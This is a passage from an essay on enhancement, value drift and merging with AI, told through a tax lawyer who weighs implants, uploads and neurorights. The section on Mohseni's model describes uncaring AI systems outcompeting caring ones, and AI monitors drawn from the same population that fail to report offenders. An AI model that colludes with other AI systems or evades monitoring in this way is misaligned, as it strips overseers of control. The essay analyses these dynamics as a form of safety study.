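Nobody is deceiving him. At the start of each week he can try different settings before the dial returns to its place, so he can find out exactly how bad 700 feels. But his preferences are circular, because he prefers each setting, with its extra money, to the one below, yet prefers 0 to 1,000. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* compares him to most of us, who like to eat but also care about our appearance. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, describes the general pattern as repeatedly acting in a way that does significant harm over time, although no single act does much. If the tax lawyer cut her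 nightly sleep by one minute each week, she would never notice a week's change, but after four years she would be sleeping almost three and a half hours less a night.

Now suppose she has fifty enhancements, and each preserves 98% of what she valued just before it. The share that remains at the end is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36.

She drops below half at the thirty-fifth step. If each step also raises her output by 5%, she ends up producing more than eleven times as much as she did at first. Each step may look good by itself, but she would probably have refused a single treatment that multiplied her output by eleven and took away 64% of what she valued.

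The 36% figure assumes that the losses fall evenly on everything she values at the time. Suppose she replaces whatever she loses with new interests of equal value to her. If each later loss fell on her newest interests, she would still have 98% of the original ones after fifty steps, but if every loss fell on the original ones, she would have none left. Competition would spread the losses unevenly, because it works against whatever reduces output the most. She might lose all of her interest in music, for example, while keeping all of her interest in tax law.

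### When the judge changes

The self-torturer knows at the end that something has gone wrong, but Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) describes a case in which the victim doesn't. Gandhi would refuse $1 million to take a pill that turned him into a murderer, but he accepts $1 million to take one that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity.

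The original Gandhi might be willing to take five such pills and no more. But after five pills he has only 95% of his pacifism, so he objects a little less to a sixth. If each version of him is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous than he already is, he never stops taking the pills and ends up killing people in the streets of Delhi.

This is value drift, a change in what someone cares about that their earlier self did not choose and would not have approved. We can discover the self-torturer's loss by asking whether he would like to go back, but the same question would not reveal the final Gandhi's loss, because he has no wish to become a pacifist again. Nobody is likely to offer the lawyer $1 million a pill, but the fear of losing her clients could have the same effect.

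In *Yes, we can! But should we?* (2026), Tomer Fekete argues that neither her earlier nor her later self can have the last word on whether a change was good. Fekete is chief science officer of a company that measures brain activity, and he writes about deliberately shaping experience by controlling the brain. If the earlier self had an absolute veto, he points out, people could not make changes they deliberately seek. The earlier self may also not understand what it is judging. Here he draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience, which concerns choices whose outcomes people can't fully appreciate until they live through them, and which may change what they want.

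Fekete compares such a person to a toddler judging whether research or raising a family makes an adult's life worth living. More information wouldn't help the toddler much, because a toddler lacks the capacities and experience needed to understand it.

But if only the later self's judgment counted, almost any change could look like a success. Someone who wanted relief from distress might become indifferent to things she had loved, and be perfectly content. Her contentment would be part of the outcome, Fekete writes, "not an independent audit of it". Her memory isn't an independent standard either, because she can compare her new life only with what she now remembers of the old one, and trying to relive an experience may alter the memory of it.

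He therefore wants people's responses to keep correcting the goal of an intervention, and disagreements between earlier and later selves to stay open to reconsideration. This is sensible, but it doesn't give the lawyer a rule for when to stop. She might trust a change only if she approves of it both just before and just after. Each of Gandhi's pills would pass that test, although the first Gandhi and the last disagree completely.

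### A loss she couldn't notice

If the lawyer's experience faded as machines took over her brain's work, she might still say that all was well. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives the best-known argument that gradual replacement needn't make experience fade. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the ache of a headache.

Suppose a surgeon replaces a man's neurons one at a time with silicon chips, until no neurons are left. Each chip responds to every signal exactly as the neuron it replaced did, so the man behaves just as he would have with his neurons. Suppose also that the silicon version feels nothing. His experience must then have either vanished suddenly or faded.

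If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would switch off a whole field of vivid experience. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because it would be an abrupt jump unlike any in the known laws of nature.

If the man's experience faded, then at some point he would have only dim experiences. Chalmers calls him Joe. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims at the bright red uniforms but sees a pale pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only the mildest twinge. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the experience doesn't fade, and that the silicon version feels what the man felt.

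The philosopher Ned Block objects that Joe isn't healthy, because the process he uses to examine his own experience is misfiring. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports this objection and adds another. Perhaps an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain and has to be made of brain tissue. As chips replace neurons, it becomes unclear whether the thing in Joe's head is still a brain, just as it is unclear how many grains of sand make a heap. Halfway through, there may be no fact about whether Joe still has the original vivid experience. He would then have no faded experience to be wrong about, and by the end he would definitely have no experience. Mogensen admits that the assumptions behind this reply are controversial.

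The argument also covers only exact functional copies, whose parts affect one another in the same way as the originals, in enough detail to determine everything the person can do. Chalmers concludes that such a copy, if possible, would have the same experience as the original. This would reassure someone considering a faithful upload.

A replacement chosen for its efficiency needn't be a faithful copy. Suppose a chip does the work of a million of the lawyer's neurons with half the energy, by skipping steps that make no difference to her legal advice. The argument doesn't show whether her experience would survive this. Chalmers notes that when experience fades in everyday life, as when people fall asleep, their functioning changes too. Changes in functioning might therefore give the lawyer some warning. But the supplier would have a commercial reason to preserve whatever made her say that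 she felt fine, since customers who complain may ask for refunds.

Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* warns that if microchips can't support experience, replacing parts of the brain with them would diminish or end a person's conscious life. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a "chip test" to find out whether microchips can. *Artificial You*, The Philosophers' Magazine's review of her 2019 book of the same name, outlines the story behind the test. A patient has a tumour in a part of the brain thought to be responsible for consciousness, and a company called iBrain makes a chip to do that part's work.

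Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, describe Schneider's procedure, in which a surgeon temporarily suppresses one small region of the brain while a chip takes over, and the patient examines her own experience. If she reports that something is missing, the surgeon stops; otherwise they go on to the next region. One failure might only mean a badly made chip, but persistent failures would suggest that silicon can't support conscious experience. Schneider doesn't expect chips to match neurons at the finest scale, so her test would cover some of the replacements that Chalmers's argument leaves out.

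Udell and Schwitzgebel doubt that passing the test would prove much. People who want the test are unwilling to take the word of someone whose brain is entirely silicon. But late in the procedure the patient's brain is almost entirely silicon, so it is unclear why anyone should trust her then. Suppose one brain region normally produces the feeling of thirst, and another checks on it by sending a signal. A well-designed chip that replaced the first region would send back the same signal the region did. The patient would sincerely report thirst, whether or not she felt anything.

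Replacing the regions one by one doesn't solve this, and an error that develops slowly can be easier to miss. People who already believe silicon can be conscious don't need the test, and most people who doubt that it can be shouldn't accept the result. Udell and Schwitzgebel still think the procedure could reveal differences in how a brain and its replacement are organised. So a patient would have good reason to stop if they noticed a gap, but would learn much less from noticing nothing.

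### Growing up and the reversal test

People's values can change without loss. Children grow up to care about very different things, and few adults mourn the six-year-old they used to be. Bostrom and Ord (2006) suggest in *The Reversal Test* that it might likewise be good for adults to keep growing intellectually, even if they eventually become rather different people. Bostrom also thinks that preventing harmful new types from arising might require a society that banned enhancement and individual experimentation, which he considers undesirable in itself. But he warns that even ordinary maturing could turn someone into an agent that cares only about competing.

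Bostrom and Ord suspect that many objections to enhancement come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose between combinations of price and reliability. Among those with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it and only 5.7% chose a cheaper, less reliable service. Among those who already had that cheaper service, 58.3% preferred to keep it and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

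Their reversal test is a way of detecting this bias. If someone thinks that raising some quantity would be bad overall, and that lowering it would be bad too, they need to explain why the present level is better than those on either side, which would otherwise be a strange coincidence. There may be a good explanation, since evolution may have produced the best level, or changing it may cost too much or be too risky. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller would probably not be worthwhile, because clothes and buildings fit people as they are.

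A second version, the double reversal test, deals with the drawbacks of changing. Suppose a poison in the water makes everyone less intelligent, and a permanent therapy restores them to their old level. Years later the poison disappears, and people are about to become cleverer than they were before it. Hardly anyone would poison the water again to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would probably have been good even without the poison.

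### Sleep and grief

Bostrom and Ord list a reduced need for sleep among the changes their test could assess. Suppose a harmless treatment cut the lawyer's need from eight hours to seven. If she objected, they would ask whether she would rather need nine. She probably wouldn't, and she can't answer that sleep keeps her healthy, because we assumed the treatment is harmless.

The double version is even harder for her to resist. Suppose a virus made everyone need ten hours of sleep, a treatment brought them back to eight, and the virus then died out, so that they needed only six. Few people would try to catch the virus again. The lawyer likes sleeping, which gives her a reason to keep the option of sleeping late, but no reason to keep needing the sleep. Her real loss would be time, because her firm will want the extra hours. She might be delighted with the treatment if she could spend those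 hours as she liked.

Losing some of her need for sleep probably wouldn't change what she cares about, so we could give some weight to her later opinion of the loss. Her reports of how well she was doing would be less reliable, because people who sleep too little barely notice their own decline.

Grief is different because few people would want to mourn twice as intensely as they do now. Anyone who also objects to mourning half as intensely has to explain why the present level is right. One possible explanation comes from Fekete, who writes that someone who wanted to feel less grief might come to value the relationship itself less. If so, a widow can't reduce her grief without changing her love for her husband. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the present level is ideal. A treatment that let her eat and sleep again while she mourned might take away nothing she wanted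 to keep.

The double reversal test does not settle the matter either. Suppose an illness made grief unbearable, and people took a drug for years to offset it. When the illness disappeared, they found that they hardly grieved at all. They might see no reason to restore their old capacity for grief, but the drug could have caused that indifference.

The reversal test can correct for status quo bias, but not for a change in the judge's values. After fifty pills, Gandhi might think it bad to become more reluctant to kill and good to become less so. He would pass easily, because the test challenges only people who object to changes in both directions. Bostrom and Ord also say that its results are less definite for very large changes. The test therefore challenges objections to each small step more strongly than objections to the total change, which is what the self-torturer most needs to consider.

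### Stopping, going back and asking a copy

Quinn thinks that the self-torturer should choose an acceptable setting in advance and stop there. But when he reaches it, one more step will still look better than stopping, and on the usual theory of rational choice he should take it. White considers whether the answer depends on when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. If the man has learned nothing new since he made his plan, he seems to have little reason to abandon it.

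*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* proposes a similar remedy for Gandhi. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who would destroy them if he took a sixth. The fence is the limit he chooses, which is arbitrary but works because he treats it as special. Alexander uses the same method to get to bed. At midnight, ten more minutes of a computer game seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep, and they still do at ten past. So he tries to see the choice as between stopping at midnight and playing all night.

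A fence works best when it limits something people can count. The lawyer could promise never to sleep less than seven hours a night, but she would struggle to define a minimum amount of grief. The penalty for breaking the promise also has to exceed the reward. If a friend holds $50,000 of her money and a partnership is worth $500,000 to her, she may break the promise and give up the deposit.

Reversible trials would help the self-torturer a lot, because he wants to go back and only the rules stop him. They would do little for Gandhi, who wouldn't use the option, and they can't reveal a loss that the person is unable to notice. The conditions of a trial matter too. Fekete describes experiments in which rats neglected their food to stimulate their own brains when they could do so only in limited daily sessions, but stopped depriving themselves when they had continuous access to both food and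 stimulation. If the lawyer tried a treatment while competing for a partnership, she would learn what she accepts under pressure, which may not be what she would choose with time to spare.

Bostrom suggests "safety pacts" to stop basic preferences from drifting as people acquire new abilities. Before changing herself, the lawyer would give people she trusts the power to undo the change if they believed it had altered her in a way she wouldn't have approved of beforehand. If she were an upload, she could give that power to a copy of herself for a set period.

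The result depends heavily on which copy the lawyer appoints as overseer. Suppose the overseer allows a loss of up to 5%, and each of the fifty enhancements preserves 98% of what she valued before that step. If she makes a new overseer before every step, each one sees a loss of only 2% and approves, and she ends up with 36% of what she originally valued. If the same original copy judges every step against her starting point, it approves two and stops the third, which would take her to 94%. Restarting this copy from the same saved state for every review would keep its values from drifting. An hour of review each month would take about 0.14% of the computing used by an upload that runs continuously.

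A copy that never changes may be like the toddler, forbidding a life it can't understand, which is the weakness Fekete sees in any earlier self. Friends may be enhancing themselves too, so their standards could shift along with the lawyer's. Once changed, she might also beg the overseer not to change her back, and Fekete holds that nobody should continue an intervention against a person's refusal. If that principle also covers reversing a change, the pact would fail in exactly the cases she made it for.

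An overseer could not detect a loss of feeling if an efficient module still gave all the right answers. Reviews also take time. If an upload waited thirty days for an overseer's verdict before each change, fifty changes would take more than four years, while a rival who waited one day for each would finish in less than two months.

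## Would merging with AI protect the values it is meant to protect?

An upload that waits thirty days for an overseer's verdict falls behind one that waits a day. A person merged with an AI would face a smaller version of this problem many times a day, because the AI would have to wait whenever it needed her decision. People who favour merging tend to treat the delay as an engineering problem, and hope a fast enough connection would let humans keep up with AI without giving up what they care about.

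### The case for merging

Musk's argument is about bandwidth, the rate at which information can pass between two systems. In September 2026 he told an interviewer that people can communicate at about 100 bits per second at best, while computers exchange trillions, as the Chinese news site 每经网 reported in *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026). Even an AI that wanted to serve people would find the exchange too slow, he argues, like a person talking to a tree. He had used the same comparison in an earlier interview reported by Fortune (2024). He expects anything that speeds up human communication to improve alignment, or how well what AI systems do matches what people want. Teslarati quotes him as saying that a fast interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem".

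By Musk's figures, a person would need about 317 years to take in what a computer can send in one second. An implant that made her a thousand times faster would cut this to about four months. Even then, the computer would be idle for nearly all of the exchange.

Altman (2017) gave a different reason in a blog post titled *The Merge*, like Vance's article. He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate the planet and only one can. He wanted "one team" whose members all care about one another, and thought a merger was "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, humanity might be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed.

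The best argument for merging is probably that a merged agent at least starts with human values. Developers have to train an AI system to care about people, and they can't be sure they have succeeded. The tax lawyer already loves her friends and hates to see anyone cheated. If she is half of the agent, nobody has to write those values down or train them into a machine. Her values may change later, but starting with them would matter a great deal if aligning AI by itself proved too hard.

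However, human values include ambition and spite. Fekete observes that a technology for reshaping minds could produce someone more compassionate, or someone who feels no remorse and enjoys dominating others, and that nothing in the method makes the first outcome more likely than the second. The first people to merge would also gain power over everyone who hadn't merged, even though those people might not have chosen them.

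By 2026 the public case for merging had become less about survival. OpenAI describes Merge Labs' mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience", and presents brain interfaces as a more direct way for people to express what they want. Its announcement doesn't mention rival species. But competition is still part of the discussion. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes investors who expect AI to become so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. *Humanity's Next Leap*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes it as hard to imagine that people could keep their grasp on the world without some fusion with machines.

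Kurzweil's case for merging is less defensive. At an event in September 2026, he called smartphones a barrier that slows people's access to AI and said he ultimately wanted to merge them with the brain. According to Oreskovic, his reason is that humans exist to push into new frontiers and "expand who we are". Someone with that goal may not mind if merging changes what they value. Such a change would be worse for the lawyer, who wants to go on caring about the same things.

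Musk himself now seems to doubt that people will stay in charge. In July 2026 The Economist's editor asked him whether humans would still be in control in ten years. He thought it unlikely, and said it was hard to imagine chimpanzees in charge of something far more intelligent (Musk, 2026, *Elon Musk on AI*). This comparison counts against his argument about bandwidth, because a faster link between a chimpanzee and a person would let the chimpanzee make its wishes known sooner, but the person would still decide what to do about them. Musk also said the most likely outcome was "incredible abundance for all", so he may expect people to live well without being in control.

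### Five minutes in a hundred

Suppose a tax opinion takes the merged lawyer 100 minutes. The machine does 95 minutes of the work, and she spends the other five deciding what the client really needs and whether the advice is honest. Then the machine becomes 1,000 times faster. Its share now takes just under six seconds, but hers still takes five minutes, so the whole opinion takes about 5.1 minutes.

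She is nearly twenty times as fast as before. But a rival firm lets the machine do her part too, and it finishes each opinion in 0.1 minutes. In an eight-hour day, she can complete 94 opinions, while the rival's machine can complete 4,800.

A faster machine would hardly help her, because even an infinitely fast one would leave five minutes of human work. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. She can get much closer to the rival only by shortening the human part. The table shows what happens if the machine takes over more of her work at the same thousandfold speed.

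| Human time per opinion | Total time | Compared with the machine alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 51 times as long |
| 1 minute | 1.1 minutes | 11 times as long |
| 6 seconds | 0.2 minutes | twice as long |
| none | 0.1 minutes | the same |

To come within 1% of the rival's speed, she would have to limit herself to about 0.06 seconds, which is too short to read a sentence, let alone judge one. She can either keep her five minutes and fall behind, or cut them and become part of an agent that keeps up but contains very little of her.

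A better interface could remove the time she spends typing and reading, but wouldn't make her think faster. It might also shorten her part of the work by guessing what she would have thought. Naomi Bashkansky, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 to work on turning brain signals into text, hopes for something like this. Bashkansky (2026) predicts in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* that AI will be "a natural, joyful extension of you", and no longer a coworker people desperately try to keep up with.

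She imagines a morning in 2027. An AI agent has been working for more than a day on a problem she gave it. She wears a band around her head and looks at the agent's graphs, text and equations for about ten seconds each. A model turns her vague confusion and annoyance into clear instructions and sends them automatically. While she makes coffee, a passing thought about tomorrow's lunch prompts the agent to update a graph she might want to show her guest.

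This would be very convenient, since a day's work would take about thirty seconds of her attention. But the instructions would come partly from the model's predictions of what she would say. The model may correctly infer that a paragraph annoys her because it is badly written. But if it makes the same inference when she is annoyed because the paragraph would mislead a client, it will return the same misleading advice in better prose. She could notice this by reading more slowly, but the system is supposed to save her that time.

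The lawyer could instead stop reviewing individual opinions and spend five minutes setting rules for the next thousand. That would add only 0.005 minutes to each opinion, making her 5% slower than the rival. If her rules are good and the machine follows them, her honesty could affect far more clients than it does now. This is the most promising way out of the dilemma, but it protects only some of what she values. Her aims can still guide the work, but she can't enjoy working through problems that she leaves to the machine. It also requires a machine that follows the spirit of her rules when something unexpected happens, and people had hoped that merging would reduce the need for such well-aligned AI.

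### What people add to a capable machine

The example assumes that the machine can do the lawyer's five minutes of work as well as she can. If her judgement makes the advice much better, clients should be willing to wait.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 106 experiments comparing people, AI systems and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone, but on average they did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, an AI system with 73%, and the two together with 69%, because people sometimes overruled the system when it was right. In another, people were better than the AI at identifying birds, with 81% accuracy against 73%, and the combination reached 90%.

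These examples fit the overall pattern, in which combining people with AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The combinations also showed more promise in creating things than in making decisions, which suggested that people might keep a role in creative work. However, the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI systems are long out of date, and none of the participants had merged with AI.

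AI has since become good at many more tasks. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. On projects where the professional still does better, a person working with AI may well beat AI alone, but the share of such projects fell from 97.5% to 58.7% in thirteen months.

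In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested human creativity directly by paying people to design small computer games with an AI coding agent. Each designer started with a plain game, such as a version of Pong, and sent the agent three rounds of instructions, playing the new version after each round. For comparison, a language model wrote a single set of instructions for the same agent and couldn't test or revise the result. Buyers then stated how much they would pay to play each new game for a minute instead of the plain one.

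The buyers in the first study offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the people's. Professional designers and game developers also lost to the AI, by 0.16 standard deviations. Some designers watched the AI work before making another game and still lost. No group of outstanding people made games that beat the AI's best. In effect, the experiment replaced the person in a human-machine team with a second machine, and buyers preferred the result.

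Knowing who had designed a game made no detectable difference to buyers. They offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the people's when they didn't know, and 6.0 cents more when they did. When asked to guess, they put the chance that a person had designed the game at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the people's.

The designers seem to have lost to the AI more because they lacked good ideas than because they lacked ways to express them. Musk could blame slow typing, since amateurs typed about 60 words of instructions per game and professionals 89, while the model wrote 235. A faster interface might have let people express more. But amateurs had expected to beat the AI by 9 cents and professionals by 17, and both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before they had played its game.

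Conlon and Schwardmann warn that their market was small and brief, with prices below a dollar and games that took minutes to design. They are unsure how far the results apply to bestselling books and music, or to scientific research. A lawyer who has known a client for twenty years also has information that a stranger designing a game could not have.

Nearly nine in ten designers at least moderately enjoyed the work that the AI took over, and four in five were at least moderately proud of what they had made. A designer who got more than ten cents' worth of pleasure from making a game could accept a price ten cents lower and carry on if she had only one buyer. But she would lose ten cents on every sale of a game she had the pleasure of making only once. With 10,000 buyers she would lose $1,000, and few people enjoy a few minutes of designing that much.

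### A partner that needs nothing

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) offers a model that helps answer whether the lawyer's machine half will keep supporting her if she adds little to the work. Biologists use "mutualism" for a relationship that benefits both partners. Some economists and technologists hope that humans and AI will have one, because each will need the other.

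The model treats humans and AI as separate parties. It can also describe the two halves of a merged agent if the machine half has its own goals. If the machine is only a tool, the second party is whoever controls it, which in the lawyer's case is probably its supplier.

Humans and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources, all of which humans had before. AI makes resources more productive in human hands, so people can be as well off as before with a smaller share. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, if resources become *s* times as productive, people need a share of 1/*s*, or 10% if *s* is 10.

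Now suppose that the AI doesn't care about people, and that they can't harm it. Let *θ* be the fraction of its output that it could produce without them. It will give up at most 1 − *θ* of the resources for their cooperation, because anything more would cost it more than doing without them. People can therefore stay as well off as before only if

1/*s* < 1 − *θ*.

With *s* at 10, an AI that needs people for 20% of its output can leave them their 10% without a net loss, provided this is also enough to keep them working. An AI that needs them for only 5% will not leave them that share. The condition doesn't depend on the AI's raw capability, so people could remain safe beside a very powerful AI that still depended on them. Even then, they might end up worse off than before. An AI that bargains hard need only offer enough to keep them working, or slightly more than they would have if negotiations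 failed. If they would lose land and energy in that case, the offer could be less than they started with.

Once the AI needs nothing from people and they have no way to make it pay for mistreating them, they depend on its goodwill. Let *α* be the weight that the AI gives to human welfare, from 0 for none to 1 for caring about nothing else. Mohseni shows that people stay as well off as before only if *α* is at least

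*κx* / (*κx* + *b*),

where *κ* is what the AI can produce with all the resources, *x* is the share that people need, and *b* is their welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the model's units. With *x* at 0.1, the minimum is 0.61 when *κ* is 10 and 0.99 when *κ* is 1,000. The more the AI could do with the resources, the more it has to care about people to leave them any.

The exact figures depend on arbitrary units, and the upward trend holds only if the AI has what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, meaning that as the AI grows more capable, extra resources become ever more valuable to it compared with their value to people. If people's productivity rose as fast as the AI's, so that both *s* and *κ* were 1,000, the minimum would stay at 0.61. An AI with easily satisfied goals would have even less reason to take what people need.

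The hope that a merged agent will start with human values is a hope that *α* will start high. Mohseni also considers whether it would stay high when many AI systems compete. Suppose systems that care about people leave them 10% of the systems' resources, systems that don't care leave them nothing, and each type grows in proportion to what it keeps. The uncaring type spreads unless expected penalties take at least 10% of its resources. If monitors catch half of the offenders and take 15% of their resources, the expected penalty is 7.5%, so the uncaring type takes over. If monitors take 25%, the expected penalty is 12.5%, and the uncaring type dies out.

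This holds only while the monitors are reliable. If they come from the same population of AI systems, some will be uncaring too and won't report the others. With the 25% penalty, the uncaring type then dies out if it starts below 20% of the population and takes over if it starts above that.

The lawyer's position is much worse than in this example. Her merged agent spends about 98% of its time on each opinion waiting for her. A penalty on firms that removed the human part would have to take about 98% of their output to make keeping her equally profitable, and any tax authority would find that hard to collect.

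Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will depend less on people and be harder for them to punish. But AI might continue to depend on people if new kinds of work that only people can do keep appearing. It might also achieve its goals without taking anything from people, leaving them no worse off.

Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, came from a real merger of two organisms. They descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. Most of their genes later moved to the host cell's nucleus, which put the host in control. They have lasted because their hosts need them. Mohseni mentions one microbe, *Monocercomonoides*, that lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way to do its essential work. If the lawyer's memories and skills had moved to the machine, she would be in much the same position as a mitochondrion, and could be discarded if the machine no longer needed her for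 whatever she still did.

### What the human half could hold on to

The lawyer might own the machine, however fast or slowly she works. Mohseni cites a proposal by Hanson that people could live on the income from their property, as retired people do, under laws that both humans and AI accept. An owner doesn't have to work quickly, or at all. She could hold shares in the firm that replaced her, sleep late and see friends.

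This might preserve more of what she values than merging would, but it gives her a reason to buy shares, not to get an implant. It also depends on someone enforcing her property rights against machines that could use the resources themselves. Mohseni argues that when people can no longer enforce those rights, either another AI must do it or the machines must have a constraint built into them. Either way, people would still have to get an AI to respect their interests.

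Legal authority could help too. If the law required a human lawyer to approve every tax opinion, no firm under that law could leave her out, so her five minutes would not put her at a competitive disadvantage. However, if the law required only a signature, lawyers would soon sign without reading. They might not earn much, either. In Mohseni's model, an AI that can buy the same service from several identical groups of people pays each group no more than it would get without a deal. A thousand lawyers bidding against one another for the right to sign would be in this position. They would have bargaining power only if they acted together, and people in general would not share it.

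Her judgement might also be worth the wait. Suppose her time costs $300 an hour, so a five-minute review costs $25, and one of the machine's opinions in 1,000 contains a mistake that would cost the client $100,000. If she always catches it, her review saves an average of $100 per opinion, and a sensible client will pay for it. If the machine improves until it makes such a mistake only once in 10,000 opinions, her review saves an average of $10, less than the $25 it costs, and the client will do without her. So competition could protect her judgement for years and then stop quite suddenly, even though her judgement had not got worse.

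The lawyer's capacities might grow along with the machine's. Fekete suggests that enlarging human capacities could be the only way to benefit from AI while staying free to decide what it is for. In the bottleneck example, an upload of her running at 1,000 times human speed would do her part in 0.3 seconds. The whole opinion would take 0.1 minutes, the same time the machine takes alone, without her giving up any of her judgement.

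This is the most direct answer to the dilemma, but it works only while she keeps up with the machine. If the machine became ten times faster again, it would finish an opinion alone in 0.6 seconds, while the merged agent would need almost 0.9, unless she also sped up or learned to do more in each second. Running a whole human mind would also have to cost no more than running a module that did the same five minutes of work. Running faster need not change what she cares about, but becoming more intelligent might, and a series of such changes could cause value drift that would not be noticeable at any single step.

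She would also depend on whoever designed the improvements. Fekete notes that a company may prefer a treatment that keeps people coming back over one that satisfies them and lets them leave. A device rewarded for reducing the distress that people report might make them happier or only less inclined to complain.

So she should settle the terms before she merges. A partner that is gaining power can't credibly promise to keep a bargain once it is the stronger party, so Mohseni recommends making binding commitments while people still have something to withhold. The lawyer could insist on the right to switch the machine off, to take her memories elsewhere and to refuse updates. A supplier that wanted her as a customer might agree to this at the start, but would have little reason to agree once she couldn't work without the machine.

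Altman thought in 2017 that merging had already begun, through phones that direct what people do and social media feeds that determine how they feel. In a footnote to *The Merge*, he wrote that he could still remember having an attention span, but that his friends' young children didn't know it was something to miss.

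## Does the law protect people who refuse to enhance?

The lawyer can insist on terms only while she is free to refuse to merge, and the value of that freedom depends on what happens to her if she refuses. Coercion comes in roughly three degrees. The strongest is force, as when an army orders her to change. A firm could instead make the change a condition of keeping her job. In the weakest form, nobody demands anything, but clients may prefer a rival who has already changed. The law protects her most against force and least against competition from rivals, which is the pressure she faces now.

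### Cognitive liberty

Cognitive liberty is the claimed right to accept or refuse changes to one's own mind. The idea dates from the early 2000s, when Richard Glen Boire wrote about it in connection with brain imaging and mind-reading, and Wrye Sententia in connection with enhancement. *On Neurorights* quotes Sententia's definition, "the right and freedom to control one's own consciousness and electrochemical thought process". Under this definition, a person exercises the same right whether they take a stimulant or decline it. Jan-Christoph Bublitz's 2013 chapter *My Mind Is Mine!?* examined cognitive liberty as a legal concept. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, argued for it to a wider audience in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023).

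In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, Ienca and Andorno (2017) think brain imaging and neural engineering may let others interfere with the freedom of a person's mind, and they propose four rights, which *Consent in flux* (2026) summarises. Cognitive liberty would protect free and competent decisions about one's own brain activity. Mental privacy would stop others from getting data about that activity without consent, and mental integrity would stop them from altering a person's mental states without consent. Psychological continuity would protect people's sense of being the same person over time.

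Rights like these, proposed or enacted, are now called neurorights. The NeuroRights Foundation, which grew out of work by the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, promotes a different list. According to *Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection*, that list would protect people's mental privacy, free will and identity, shield them from bias, and give everyone fair access to enhancement.

Most of these rights would help the lawyer only in special cases. Her firm would violate her right to mental integrity if it secretly put a stimulant in the office coffee, and her right to mental privacy if it read her brain activity without her consent. A right of fair access wouldn't help her, because she doesn't want the treatment. Cognitive liberty comes closest to a right to refuse, but it equally protects her colleagues' wish to sleep less.

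### Chile's constitution and a headset

In October 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that scientific and technological development serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. The amendment also requires legislators to regulate the use of technology on people, with special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. A bill on neurorights was still pending when Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri criticised both the bill and the amendment in *Neuroderechos en Chile*.

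Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, soon took the American company Emotiv to court. In March 2022 he had received its Insight headset, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. His free licence did not let him export his recordings, which Emotiv kept in its cloud. Girardi complained that this exposed him to hacking, surveillance and the sale of his brain data. Emotiv replied that he had agreed to its terms and that these risks were hypothetical. It also said that it anonymised the data it kept for research, and that Chilean law treats such data as statistics.

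The Supreme Court of Chile (2023) reversed a lower court and decided for Girardi. It held that accepting a product's terms does not count as agreeing to take part in scientific research, which needs specific consent. It also held that the authorities should examine such a technology before anyone sells it. The court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and the health and customs authorities to assess the headset. It did not grant Girardi's request to halt sales until Emotiv changed its privacy policy.

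For someone who wants to refuse enhancement, the most useful part of the Girardi ruling is its narrow view of consent. A court that reasoned the same way might not accept that a lawyer who signs an employment contract has agreed to whatever brain treatment the firm later chooses. But the case concerned a company's use of data from a man who chose to wear the headset, so it offers little guidance on what an employer may do to someone who refuses.

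### International, European and American rules

In November 2025 the 194 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. According to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*, it calls on governments to prevent misuse in commercial and employment settings and warns about products that influence behaviour or foster dependency. The Recommendation also covers companies and research organisations, but it is not legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, so the lawyer couldn't sue her firm under it.

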